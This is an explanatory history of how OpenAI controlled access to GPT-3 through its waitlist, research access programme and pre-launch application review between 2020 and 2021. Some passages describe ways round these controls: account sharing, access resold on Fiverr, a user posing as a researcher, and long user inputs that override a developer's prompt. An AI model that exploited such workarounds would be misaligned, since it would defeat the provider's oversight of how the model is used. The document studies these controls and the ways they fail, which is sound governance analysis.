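# How OpenAI reviewed and approved GPT-3 applications, 2020 to 2021

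## GPT-3 and OpenAI's reasons for offering it only through an API

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives. OpenAI, the artificial-intelligence laboratory that built it, described it in a paper in May 2020 and began offering it to outside developers that June. Customers' programs sent text to OpenAI's computers and got text back through an application programming interface, or API. Customers could not download the model, and they needed OpenAI's permission to use the API. Developers eventually needed a second permission to put GPT-3 into a product for other people. AI researchers at the time normally published their models for anyone to copy, but this arrangement let one company decide which uses of a very general tool could go ahead.

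### One model for many tasks

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a large body of text, most of it from the web, to predict the next token, a chunk of text that may be a short word such as "dog" or part of a longer one. Given some text, the model assigns probabilities to the tokens that might follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The user's text is called the prompt, and the text the model adds is called the completion. OpenAI also charged by the token. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, notes that a token cost the same whether the user sent it or the model produced it.

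The largest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, against 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested how the extra size affected performance. Until then, developers usually adapted a model to a particular task by training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead left the parameters unchanged and put a description of the task and some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the prompt. For instance, a prompt might contain an instruction to translate into French, the phrase "sea otter" with its French equivalent, and then the word "cheese", which the model should complete with "fromage". With other prompts, the same model corrected grammar, answered trivia questions and added three-digit numbers. It scored 71.2% on one trivia test, a record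 for models that had to answer from memory, but did poorly on some tests of reading and inference.

Setting up a new task therefore took a few lines of ordinary writing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, promised that customers would need "no machine learning expertise", according to Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*. This ease of use made the product appealing but also made misuse harder to address, since nothing in the model itself limited it to uses such as writing assistance and kept it from producing spam.

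### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI had run into this difficulty in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that such models could be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people online, produce abusive or faked social media posts, and generate spam and phishing. OpenAI's larger worry was that machines would make disinformation campaigns cheaper to run. It released a much smaller version first, then larger ones in stages, and the full model in November 2019. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded that it could not know of every threat.

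Some critics had called OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 a publicity stunt, and it was still disputed in 2025, when OpenAI described it as an example of outsized caution. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company who had worked on the release, objected to this description. In his view, OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared the lessons, which was exactly what it later recommended.

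GPT-3 gave people more reason to fear disinformation. Brown and colleagues asked people in the United States to distinguish short news articles written by the model from articles written by human journalists. Participants were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and they did no better with articles of about 500 words. When the articles came from a deliberately bad model, participants were right 86% of the time.

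Running a campaign is much harder than fooling a reader with a single article, however. The same researchers monitored forums where people discuss misinformation, malware and fraud, and found few experiments with language models since the first burst of interest in GPT-2, and no successful deployments. Reliability was one obstacle, because a social media bot that wrote coherently 99% of the time would still need a person to catch the rest, which limits how far the operation can grow. Brown and colleagues expected later models to be more reliable and easier to steer, and so more attractive to malicious users.

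### What a provider can do with a hosted model

Releasing a model means publishing its weights, the file of parameter values that training produced. Anyone with the file and adequate hardware can run the model, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and share copies. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) stresses that the developer cannot take the file back if harm is discovered later, and cannot count on it staying with the first recipients.

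Releasing only part of a model does little to control how people use it. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the final piece of code that produces its text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could get no text from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them its full output, including the offensive replies.

With an API, the model file stays with the provider, which can refuse applicants, cap how much text a customer generates, inspect inputs and outputs, and close accounts. Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The provider can decide whether a particular use, such as a customer's translation tool, is acceptable and change that decision later, rather than having to make a single, permanent decision about whether the whole model is safe to release.

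OpenAI's control over access was useful only while nobody else offered an equivalent model without conditions. Other groups' open copies of GPT-2 overtook OpenAI's staged release within four to seven months. GPT-3 took far more computing to train, and splitting the model across many machines made the engineering harder. By February 2022, EleutherAI, a loose research collective that set out to copy GPT-3, had built a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Much of OpenAI's power over developers therefore came from the cost of training, and OpenAI would have had that power under any set of rules.

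### The three stated reasons

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the models. One was that sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. OpenAI had started as a non-profit in 2015 and formed a for-profit arm in 2019. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it needed the for-profit arm to pay enormous computing bills. Microsoft invested $1 billion at around the same time. On the API's launch day, VentureBeat cited an estimate that training GPT-3 alone had cost more than $12 million.

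Another reason was the cost of running such large models. They required expertise and expensive hardware (VentureBeat's figure for GPT-3 was over 350 gigabytes of memory), so published weights would have been of little use to anyone except larger companies, whereas a small firm could afford to rent access. This is true, but it is a reason for offering an API and hardly a reason against publishing the weights as well.

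OpenAI's remaining reason was the risk of misuse. It argued that it could not easily predict what people would build, and that it therefore "feels inherently safer" to start with an API and "broaden access over time". A provider can relax API rules that prove too strict, but it cannot take back weights it has published. This argument holds even if GPT-3 was not especially dangerous, as long as OpenAI did not yet know how dangerous it was. That premise gained some support after about two years of running the API, when OpenAI wrote that misuse often came in forms other than those it had feared most. The argument does not settle how strict the provider should be at the start, or what evidence should persuade it to relax.

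It is hard to tell from OpenAI's own account which reason mattered most, because selling access to GPT-3 and controlling its use both required the company to be able to withhold it.

Shevlane's thesis gives a more direct account of the decision, based on interviews with OpenAI staff, who appear under pseudonyms. One of them, "Cameron", recalled that the API began in about January 2020 as an internal tool. Cameron said that OpenAI learned more about the big models when more people in the organisation could play with them. Colleagues soon noticed that the tool might be good enough to sell. Cameron also mentioned the agreement with Microsoft and "a slight incentive to try and make some money". In Cameron's account, the API grew out of convenience and opportunity, but another member of staff, "Robin", saw it as a way of "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2".

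The two motives were in tension. Cameron also told Shevlane that the GPT-3 team had delayed its paper and made it deliberately dull, to avoid drawing attention to what the model could do and spurring others on. But a product needs attention, and worldwide searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July 2020, after early users of the API had begun posting their experiments online.

Shevlane describes the API as a strategy against misuse but expressly does not claim that OpenAI's decision-makers thought of it that way. They may have chosen it for business reasons, with protection against misuse as an added benefit, and a few interviews cannot settle the question. Business reasons alone would probably have led OpenAI to offer an API, since other companies already sold AI systems that way, but it is less clear that they would have led it to review what each customer meant to build.

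On 22 September 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that it would license GPT-3 to one company, Microsoft, for Microsoft's own products and services, in addition to offering the model through the API.

### The June launch and the September revision

The API opened on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, limited to users OpenAI had admitted, and was free for the first two months. Early testers included Reddit, the study-tool company Quizlet, the legal technology firm Casetext, researchers at the Middlebury Institute, and Latitude, the maker of the text adventure game AI Dungeon. OpenAI said from the start that it would cut off access for harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). In a Q&A below the announcement, it added intentional deception and, more generally, "physical or mental harm to people".

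OpenAI's page still carries the June date, but the questions and answers on it date from 18 September 2020. Anyone who assumes the whole page is from June will date the review of finished applications too early. A copy of the post from 31 July, *OpenAI API* (2020), preserves the older wording. Both versions give the same three reasons for an API, but the answer about misuse differs.

In the older answer, OpenAI promised to terminate harmful uses and said it had so far "individually vetted" the beta's users, but it mentioned no check on finished products. By September it was "limiting access to approved customers and use cases", and an application had to pass a "mandatory production review process" before going live. OpenAI could now also cut off a developer, even a well-intentioned one, whose application had too few safeguards against misuse by its end users.

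In the summer, OpenAI expected to "expand and refine" the categories of use that it would shut down, but in September it wrote about refining the categories that it was "able to support". Under the new wording, developers had to wait for OpenAI's approval, whereas before they could go ahead unless it objected. The revision proves that the review existed by 18 September 2020, though OpenAI may well have been checking some applications before it described the practice in public.

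### Permission to experiment and permission to launch

Developers had to pass two checks. One was the waitlist, which controlled who could use the API. According to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*, applicants filled in a form about their background and their reasons for wanting access. Those OpenAI admitted could try prompts on a web page called the Playground or write programs that called the model.

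OpenAI reviewed products before launch. According to Packt's developer guide *Going live*, an application counted as live once it served the API's output to more than five people, including colleagues, so even a private trial with six users needed approval. A developer who launched without approval could lose access immediately and without warning, perhaps permanently. Admission from the waitlist did not guarantee later approval, and someone who only wanted to experiment might never need the review.

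The waitlist and the review began and ended at different times. The waitlist ran from the launch in June 2020 until 18 November 2021, when, VentureBeat reported, OpenAI let any developer in a supported country sign up. OpenAI's public account of its rules did not mention the review until September 2020, and the review continued after the waitlist ended. Shevlane found in early 2022 that anyone in an approved country could open an account and start building that day, but still had to ask OpenAI before launching. The review had ended by 1 March 2023, when Altman announced its removal in a tweet that Gizmodo (2023) reproduced.

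## The waitlist and the research access programme

### The first users

OpenAI had let a group of companies and researchers try the API before announcing it, so they never had to join the waitlist. VentureBeat listed them on launch day. They included Reddit, Quizlet, Casetext, the search company Algolia, the messaging company MessageBird, the companion chatbot maker Replika and the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school of international studies. OpenAI named several of these partners in its launch post but did not explain how it had chosen them.

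Everyone else had to sign up, and VentureBeat reported that only "qualified customers" would get access. Brockman told Vanian that OpenAI would not sell to organisations whose uses broke its ethics code. That rule excluded the worst applicants, but OpenAI could not use it to choose among the many people who wanted to build something harmless.

### The application form

Applicants filled in a web form, and a few later published its questions. One such account is *How we got access to GPT-3 in 5 days* by Flowrite, a start-up that had applied by about early September 2020 to build an email-writing tool. In the main question, OpenAI asked applicants to describe briefly how they might use the API. Those who were unsure could describe their current product or service instead. OpenAI also invited "initial thoughts" on the benefits and risks of the proposed use. Flowrite's answer ran to about 200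 words.

Farhan recalls in *How Did We Get Private Beta Access in GPT-3 Within 1 Day* that OpenAI also asked applicants what ideas they were excited to build. Farhan's marketing company, Markopolo.ai, answered with an elevator pitch that gave a problem, a solution and a selling point. Applicants could also indicate on the form whether they wanted to build a new product or add GPT-3 to an existing one, according to Garg's *How to get access to OpenAI GPT-3 API*.

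OpenAI had to take most of these answers on trust. Garg, a developer who was writing a guide to the API, advised people to apply from an email address at their own company or website, because applicants who did so seemed to fare better. OpenAI had no official rule about this. If the pattern was real, it may be because reviewers could check a company's website more quickly than a stranger's intentions.

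In a companion piece, *What it takes to build a product with OpenAI GPT-3*, Garg told readers to join the waitlist as early as possible, even with a rough idea, because the finished product did not have to match it. The product still had to follow OpenAI's guidelines, but OpenAI would check that later.

### The wait

OpenAI began admitting people from the waitlist in mid-July 2020, about a month after the launch. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* described the company as "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants. By late August, according to a ZDNet article that Flowrite quotes, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications and was being "judicious about access" while it learned what the models could do in the real world. According to Educative, OpenAI added developers in batches and closely watched what they did.

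Waiting times varied widely. In *Open AI GPT-3 Access*, a discussion on the forum of the app-building tool Bubble, a developer who had applied in July was still waiting, while two others said they had got access within a few weeks. Garg's first application, in July 2020, was never approved, but Garg applied again in January and got access the next day. By then, Garg considered anything over a week a long wait.

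A developer whom OpenAI's staff addressed as Stuart opened a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Broken Waitlist with GPT-3 needs Discussing*, to complain of waiting about eight months for access, which came in December. If Stuart joined the waitlist after the API opened in June, the wait was at most about six months.

Applicants did not need a business plan. In *Experiments in expectation on GPT-3*, a fiction writer who signs as CJW describes proposing to use the model as a successor to the cut-up technique, in which a writer slices up texts and rearranges the pieces. CJW had half expected OpenAI to ignore the proposal and, after getting in, could not tell whether it had impressed someone or OpenAI was "letting any old chump get in".

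By March 2021 OpenAI had tens of thousands of developers on the platform, many of them without a traditional background in AI or software engineering. Nobody outside the company can calculate an acceptance rate from this figure, because they don't know how many more people had applied since August 2020.

### Ways round the queue

Several applicants got access sooner by contacting OpenAI directly. Flowrite's founders had seen tweets suggesting that an email to Brockman could speed things up, so they wrote to him and a few colleagues. They also photographed themselves with a flipchart on which they had drawn "some love" for OpenAI. They got access five days after applying. Farhan emailed Brockman and another employee and reports getting access within a day. Shevlane saw a researcher complain on Twitter about being left out and, the next day, thank the chief technology officer for access. Shevlane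 got access after asking someone at OpenAI for an interview.

These accounts come almost entirely from people who succeeded, and two are from companies with products to promote. People who emailed Brockman and heard nothing had less reason to write about it, so there is no way to tell how well the method usually worked, or whether Flowrite would have got in as quickly without it.

Stuart objected to the whole practice, saying that some people had skipped the queue through "the right connection" and that someone on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, was selling access for $395 and had reviews from buyers. An OpenAI employee replied that the company did its best to run the waitlist fairly and without bias, and that selling access broke its terms of use. The employee added that such incidents might happen from time to time with tens of thousands of users, but did not address the complaint about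 connections.

### Screening or rationing

OpenAI screened applicants to some degree. It asked about risks on the application form, and in July 2020 it wrote that it had vetted its users individually. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) described developers waiting for OpenAI to review them before they could get even experimental access.

OpenAI would have needed a queue even if it had trusted every applicant. GPT-3 was expensive to run and the API was free at first, so each new user added costs but no revenue. Staff time was also short. Garg wrote that somebody at OpenAI reviewed each application by hand. At five minutes each, 20,000 applications would take one person most of a working year.

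Garg's own case looks more like rationing. If OpenAI had judged Garg a risk in July, it is odd that it approved a second application in a day, though the second form may have been better or OpenAI may have relaxed its standards by January. Flowrite and Farhan also got in quickly, which suggests that the check itself was short and that most of the wait was for someone to start it.

The two purposes also overlapped. OpenAI did not yet know how people would use GPT-3, so keeping the number of users small was a precaution even if each user was trustworthy. With fewer accounts, staff could look at each one more closely and had less to undo if something went wrong. An applicant on the waitlist would not have been able to tell whether the delay came from a shortage of computing capacity or a deliberate policy of slow growth.

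Applicants who failed to get in describe waiting, and none mentions a refusal that gave a reason. They could not tell whether a reviewer had rejected their application or nobody had read it. Flowrite, which had already gained access, guessed that OpenAI favoured ideas that might bring in revenue, benefit society or help improve the API.

### What an admitted developer received

A successful applicant got an API key, a secret code that a program sends with each request so that OpenAI can tell whose account to charge. The applicant could also try prompts in the Playground without writing code. Garg used the Playground to build an email writer. His prompt contained one worked example and then a new sentence, which GPT-3 expanded into an email. Once a prompt worked, the applicant could export it as code and put it into a program.

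The Playground had controls for model size, output length and "temperature", which sets how often the software picks less likely words. It could also colour each word by the probability the model had assigned to it. OpenAI supplied ready-made examples, including one that corrected grammar and one that summarised a passage for a child of about seven.

Developers worked under some supervision even at this stage. The Playground flagged text that its filter classed as sensitive, and CJW found this "puritanical". The word "high" could trigger a warning, and a two-sentence horror story in which the contestants on a television show kill each other also triggered one. Each account also had a usage quota, and developers had to apply to OpenAI to raise it. Shevlane connects the quotas partly with the risk that a customer might collect enough of GPT-3's output to train a copy of it.

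Most people who got access to GPT-3 had not launched a product by the spring of 2021. In March, OpenAI had tens of thousands of developers and counted more than 300 applications using GPT-3, which is at most a couple of applications for every hundred developers.

### The academic access programme

Academic researchers could apply for free use of the API through a separate form. The July 2020 version of *OpenAI API* mentioned this programme only as a way to study misuse with outside researchers. By September, according to *OpenAI API*, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants and was starting with "a very limited number of researchers". It already had some results from the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle.

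The number of applicants is surprisingly large for a research programme, and it matches the rough figure ZDNet had given about three weeks earlier for all API applications. Either that many researchers had applied to the programme, or OpenAI was counting everyone who had asked for API access. OpenAI's wording supports the first explanation, but the second seems at least as likely.

OpenAI gave priority to research on fairness and representation, including how the model portrays different groups of people. According to Shevlane, the form also listed robustness, interdisciplinary research, the potential for misuse and "model exploration", meaning the search for abilities nobody had noticed yet.

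A later version of the form, OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program Application*, is like a short grant application, with questions about the applicant's research questions, design, timeline, budget and past work. Some of these questions may have been added after 2020. According to the form, OpenAI will reply only to applicants it selects. The programme's purpose has also changed, since researchers no longer need it to get access to the models. It now offers them up to $1,000 in credits, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

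About four months after the launch, the OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron said the research access programme covered more than 15 universities. Some of its senior academics were each responsible for ten investigators with ten different projects, and OpenAI left much of the choice of research to them. This let a small staff support many projects, but OpenAI had to rely on the professors' judgement about the people doing the work.

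Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two academics sceptical of language models, did not get access. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020, they wrote that OpenAI had put them off indefinitely despite repeated requests, while giving the media wide access. They called this "a serious breach of scientific ethics". Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran their tests for them. In one, GPT-3 continued a story about someone drinking cranberry juice mixed with a little grape juice by writing that the drinker was dead. Because they depended on his help, they could try only a fairly small number of examples and may have missed more serious faults.

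They offered no evidence that OpenAI had kept them out because they were critics, and the length of the queue could explain the delay. Their complaint is still serious because OpenAI was deciding who could test a product it was about to sell, so even a genuine backlog could leave the public with too few independent tests.

OpenAI also had something to lose by excluding researchers. Shevlane argues that this would have given them more reason to build an open copy of GPT-3, which anyone could have used without following OpenAI's rules. Outside users were also good at discovering what the model could do. Cameron recalled that OpenAI's researchers had tried to make GPT-3 write software, and that users then got much better results with better prompts.

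BigScience, a project organised by the company Hugging Face to build an open model, complained that many academic organisations could not use GPT-3, and that those that could had no access to its training data. "Robin", another of Shevlane's interviewees at OpenAI, acknowledged that API users could not inspect the model's internal workings, but thought that much of the research requiring such access could be done on smaller models.

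### Judging people before their products

The waitlist let OpenAI turn away anyone who openly proposed something harmful, and it tied each key to an account that OpenAI could watch and close. But a dishonest applicant only had to describe a respectable project. One of Shevlane's interviewees, "Alexis", thought it would be easy to pose as a researcher studying fake news and "secretly run like a fake news factory on the side".

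OpenAI's approval also covered the account holder, who might not be the person using the model. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, an undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to show that GPT-3 could write blog posts that would pass for human work. Porr had no access, but found a doctoral student to run the prompts and send back the results. For each post Porr wrote a title, a summary and the opening sentences, then chose among five to ten continuations and barely edited the result. One post reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. The experiment ended after about two weeks because Porr chose to stop, not because OpenAI noticed. Marcus and Davis had used the same workaround for ordinary research, and the buyers on Fiverr were paying for something similar.

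Honest applicants were hard to assess because they had no product to inspect yet. Flowrite started building after it got access and launched five weeks later. When OpenAI read its 200 words, Flowrite had not yet made the design decisions that would determine how much text a user could generate, whether users had to log in, and what would happen if someone asked for abusive emails. OpenAI could judge these things only once the product existed.

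## The pre-launch review, step by step

### The five-person rule

Developers with an API key from OpenAI could build an application and try it on up to five people without further approval. Beyond that number, the application counted as live and OpenAI had to approve it. This rule comes from Packt's guide, an extract from Steve Tingiris's handbook for developers, *Exploring GPT-3* (2021).

On OpenAI's forum, a developer posting as Cents asked whether the rule applied to a program that formatted documents and that users didn't interact with directly. Someone else asked about an application that used only the API's search function, which generates no text. An OpenAI employee replied that the general public, internal teams and outside beta testers all counted towards the five, and that search needed approval too.

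A third developer in the thread planned to have GPT-3 read public comments and name any musicians they mentioned. The server would look up each name in its own database, tag the comment with the matching entry and discard GPT-3's answer, so visitors would never see text the model had written. The employee still considered this serving API output in a live application and recommended applying, adding that the process was "pretty quick".

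People who used GPT-3 for their own writing were apparently exempt. In the thread *Who to contact for publishing?*, the writer of a short film wanted OpenAI to look at a script because OpenAI's filter had flagged some passages GPT-3 had produced. Another user replied that, according to the safety team, only applications that let other people generate content needed approval. This is second-hand, but it fits the application form, which covers only software.

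So a website that tagged comments with musicians' names needed a review, while a film script partly written by GPT-3 did not. This makes some sense if the worry is who can operate the model, though it seems backwards if the worry is what the audience will read. OpenAI had given the scriptwriter access and could close the account, but it knew nothing about the visitors to a developer's website, who reached GPT-3 through the developer's key. Even so, the musician tagger gave its visitors almost no control over the model, and the exemption for writers would also have covered blog posts like Liam Porr's.

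The penalties for launching without approval were a revoked key and perhaps a permanent block, which would stop a product from working. Detecting an unapproved launch was probably harder than punishing one. A key identified the developer but not the product's users, so six light users could look much like one busy tester. OpenAI's later App Registration form required developers to send an ID for each end user as a condition of launching.

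Garg compared the review to Apple's approval of apps for its App Store, except that OpenAI did not host the products. Developers ran them on servers they chose and could change them at any time. Approval therefore applied to the product as OpenAI had reviewed it, and a developer who added a feature to an approved application had to apply again.

### The surviving form

Developers applied through an online form called the Pre-Launch Review Request. The surviving copy is a late one, with a notice at the top that marks the form as deprecated and directs developers to a "simplified App Review form". OpenAI probably added the notice around 9 March 2022, the date its *Usage policies* changelog gives for a change to "App Review".

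Some of the questions are certainly older than the notice. Garg's guide links to the same form, and in August 2021 Tingiris described one that also collected contact details, a LinkedIn profile, a video and information about the product's use. It is less clear what developers had to fill in during autumn 2020. That September, *OpenAI API* said that reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and who the end users were. The surviving form covers these topics in more detail.

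OpenAI first asked developers for their name, the email address of their API account, a LinkedIn profile, a company and a website. A reviewer could use these details to match the request to an account and check whether the company existed and did the kind of work it described. But developers could answer "N/A" for the profile and the website, and "Personal Usage" in place of a company. This allowed hobbyists to apply, but it also allowed applicants to withhold information that a reviewer could have used to check who they were.

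Developers then had to confirm that they had read the use-case guidelines, OpenAI's list of which kinds of application it would approve. They described the application in no more than five lines, ticked the API features it used and chose the category that best fit its main purpose. A reviewer could tell from these answers which guidelines applied. The features also gave a first idea of the risk, since an application that only searched documents could go wrong in fewer ways than one that wrote new text.

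### The video

For each feature, developers recorded a video of up to two minutes to show OpenAI the application handling several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. They could send a link to an unlisted YouTube video or a shared file, so they did not have to reveal an unreleased product publicly.

Such a video could show a reviewer things that a written description might leave out: that the product existed, what a user saw on the screen, and how much freedom the user had in typing a request. The bad input was the most useful part. If a developer of an email-writing tool typed in a request for a racist joke, the tool might refuse, produce a polite but irrelevant email, or write the joke. A developer who had never tried this would find out what the tool did while making the recording.

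The developer chose the bad input, however, and could keep recording until the application handled it well. GPT-3's output also varied from one run to the next, so one refusal on video was weak evidence that the application would refuse again, let alone that it would withstand a user who kept rephrasing the request. *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) says that OpenAI also "red teamed" applications, meaning that it attacked them as a hostile user might to find vulnerabilities. OpenAI did not say how many it tested this way, or whether it did so before or after approving them.

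### Length limits and sample prompts

The next part of the form dealt with security and risk. OpenAI asked for the largest input an end user could enter, in characters, and the largest output the application could request, in tokens. The developer set the output limit with the max_tokens parameter, which stopped the completion at that length. If features had different limits, the developer had to list each limit.

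OpenAI told developers to exclude from the input figure any text their program added to the prompt behind the scenes. If an email tool placed a user's sentence of up to 200 characters after 1,500 characters of instructions and worked examples, the developer would report 200. That figure better measures how much control the user has. A user with 200 characters can say what an email should be about, but one with 5,000 has room to write new instructions and examples. Because GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, these might outweigh the developer's own and turn the email tool into a general-purpose text generator.

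The output limit controlled how much text a user could get from each request. A tool that stops after 50 tokens can produce a subject line or a short reply, but someone who wanted a fake news article would have to assemble it from several outputs.

These numbers mattered to developers because OpenAI tied some approvals to them. According to a guideline quoted in the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline*, OpenAI sometimes approved summarisers that took at most one paragraph, or 150 tokens, and used its content filter. The developer who quoted it was unsure whether the limit applied to a user's whole submission or to each API call. After a reply, the developer concluded that a program might be able to take 600 tokens and split them into four calls. If so, the cap did little to restrict how much text a user could have summarised, and a reviewer would need to know both the total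 input and the size of each call.

OpenAI also asked for a few sample prompts, especially from developers who wanted more than the default token limits. Developers used the prompt to give GPT-3 its task, so it was the closest thing on the form to the product's source code. A reviewer could see where the user's words went, whether its examples kept the model to a narrow subject, and whether the application did what the five-line description claimed.

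### End users and safeguards

Developers had to say who would use the product, for example businesses, research laboratories or academics, and give the terms of any free trial. A tool sold to a few companies under contract is easier to police than one open to the public, because the developer knows the customers and can cut off any who misuse it. Free trials weaken this protection if a banned user can sign up for another. Garg advised developers that charging for an application improved its chances of approval, and that they could still offer a limited trial. Garg did not cite an OpenAI rule for this, but payment leaves a record of the customer and makes it more expensive to open many accounts.

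OpenAI's broadest question in this part of the form was what the developer had done to reduce risk. OpenAI suggested measures such as limiting how often people could use the application, restricting what prompts could cover, filtering content, having a person check the output, and monitoring use. It also asked how the developer handled personal information, what data they collected on the quality and safety of outputs, and whether users would learn that an AI had written the text.

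In *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, Harish asked whether a developer could say "AI" without naming OpenAI. An OpenAI employee replied that this was fine as long as users knew that no human had written the content. The guidelines prohibited applications that misled users about this.

Garg turned the question on safeguards into a list of features to build. Users should have to log in before reaching GPT-3 and should have a way to report unpleasant or poor outputs. The developer should be able to see a sudden rise in use by one person, or in requests containing a particular keyword. Most of this is ordinary work for a company selling software online, as Garg pointed out, but it could take much longer than writing the prompt.

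A reviewer could read a description of these measures but could not easily confirm them. For monitoring in particular, OpenAI was approving a plan. A video of a login page could not show that somebody would read the abuse reports six months later, and a product with no more than five users so far would have few reports to show.

The form ended by asking for general comments, such as which part of the application had been hardest to build and what features the developer would like to see. The answers would have been useful to the people developing the API, though they had no obvious bearing on safety.

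### The spending quota

OpenAI capped how much each account could use, and developers preparing to launch had to estimate how much they would need. To help them, the form gave approximate prices of $60 per million tokens for davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, and $6 per million for curie, a smaller one.

The quota capped how many tokens a developer could use, but developers paid only for the tokens they used. A developer with a quota of 10 million tokens who used 5 million paid for 5 million, or about $300 with davinci. Asking for a generous quota therefore cost nothing in itself, and developers who expected to grow had good reason to ask for one.

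A reviewer could use the estimate to check whether the volume made sense for the product. A tool for a dozen lawyers that needed as many tokens as a popular game would need an explanation. The quota also limited the damage if someone stole the developer's key or found a way to abuse the application, since the API would stop responding when the quota ran out.

The quota was a fairly loose limit on misuse, however. By Garg's rule of thumb, a token is about four characters, so a 280-character social media post is about 70 tokens. At davinci's price, $100 would pay for almost 24,000 such posts, not counting the tokens in the prompts. A legitimate business could need several times that budget. A quota large enough for an ordinary product was therefore also large enough for a sizeable spam campaign, and OpenAI had to rely on the rest of the review to distinguish them.

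OpenAI also had a practical use for the estimates. According to *Exploring GPT-3*, approval helped both OpenAI and developers plan the computing resources that an application would need at launch and as it grew. The book mentions that the form asked about growth plans, which would be an odd question if the review were only about safety. The review was partly a way to manage demand for expensive hardware, as the waitlist had been.

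### The reviewers and their answers

The form gave an email address where developers could write to OpenAI's "safety specialists" about a request. OpenAI said it would typically reply within two business days, and the employee in Cents's thread said one to two. Applicants got no confirmation email or copy of their answers. The form also did not save their progress, so both OpenAI and Tingiris advised them to write their answers in a separate document first.

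OpenAI said its reply could be an approval, a request for more information or, "in some cases", a refusal. The two-day target applied to this first reply. OpenAI could meet it by asking a question on the second day, but the developer still could not launch, so the target does not show how long a complicated application took from start to finish.

At first, developers had little idea how much detail OpenAI wanted. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer named jkane asked whether OpenAI or anyone with an approved application had published a successful request, and whether the reviewers cared how compelling or original an idea was. An OpenAI employee who had recently joined to work on developers' experience of the safety process answered that the review was mainly meant to make sure products were safe. The employee said that a high-level summary of the system would be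 enough, and that OpenAI would ask if it needed more.

OpenAI defined safety broadly. The definition in its guidelines, as quoted by Tingiris, covers physical, psychological and social harm, with examples ranging from death and injury to distress and misinformation. A reviewer could therefore object to a badly designed quiz as well as to a tool for fraud. But nothing in the employee's answer suggests that OpenAI rejected products for being dull or unlikely to make money.

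The same employee wrote that "we want to help people get approved". When OpenAI refused a request, it tried to explain why so that the developer could change the product and try again. Developers could also email the team with questions. Tingiris likewise expected that OpenAI might require changes before completing a review.

This was considerably more help than people on the waitlist had received, but it came late. Developers had to build a working product before getting a decision, because OpenAI wanted a video of it. Tingiris and Garg both told readers to study the guidelines before investing much time, but the guidelines did not settle every case. Another developer in jkane's thread could not tell whether a use in the grey area was likely to pass on review or would almost certainly fail without an exceptional defence. For a small company, the answer could determine whether the product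 was worth building.

### Conditions of approval

In March 2021, OpenAI wrote that it reviewed all applications and approved only those that used GPT-3 responsibly. Developers had to add safeguards before their applications went into production. OpenAI's examples were rate limits, user verification together with testing, or a human in the loop. Since it listed these as alternatives, reviewers probably chose measures to suit each product rather than requiring all of them.

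This helps to explain an answer in jkane's thread that seems to contradict it. A developer asked whether a product had to meet every requirement in the questionnaire straight away, hoping to launch soon and improve some aspects gradually because customers might not want the product. OpenAI's employee replied that the questionnaire contained no requirements and was meant to show the company which risks it might need to reduce. So a developer could submit the form with a safeguard missing, and the reviewer could then decide whether that product needed it.

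A rate limit caps how many requests a user can make in a given time. An email tool might allow 30 an hour, which is enough for someone answering messages but would slow down someone trying to produce thousands of posts. The limit works only if the application can tell its users apart, so it depends on user verification, or checking who is behind an account. Without a login, a person can start again in a new browser window, and if sign-up is easy, they can open 20 accounts.

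OpenAI did not explain what it meant by "testing". The testing probably included giving the application hostile or irrelevant inputs, as developers had to do for the video.

Putting a human in the loop meant that a person had to read or edit the model's output before anyone used it. This is a good way to catch GPT-3's mistakes, since an employee who reads a suggested reply to a customer can delete a made-up refund policy before the customer sees it. It offers less protection against bad intentions, because the person approving the text may be the one who wants to do harm, but it does slow that person down. Brown and colleagues had noted that the need to check unreliable output was an obstacle to automated disinformation. Requiring a person to approve each text would keep that obstacle in place even as models improved.

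OpenAI also offered developers a content filter that classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. The company set it to be cautious and acknowledged that it therefore flagged more harmless text. Developers who used it had to decide whether to block sensitive text and lose some good answers, or allow it and rely on the filter to identify unsafe text correctly.

### An example: GPT Answers

Tingiris's book shows readers how to build a small web application called GPT Answers and then prepare it for review. Users type questions into a web page and get answers drawn from documents the developer has supplied.

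It relies on the API's Answers endpoint. The developer uploads a file of documents in advance. When a user asks a question, the endpoint searches the file for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and GPT-3 writes an answer. *Exploring GPT-3* explains that this gives the developer more control than the ordinary completion function because the file serves as a "source of truth".

A reader who built GPT Answers and showed it to four friends would not need to contact OpenAI. A shop that put it on its website to answer customers' questions would need to, and so would a company that offered it to six of its own staff.

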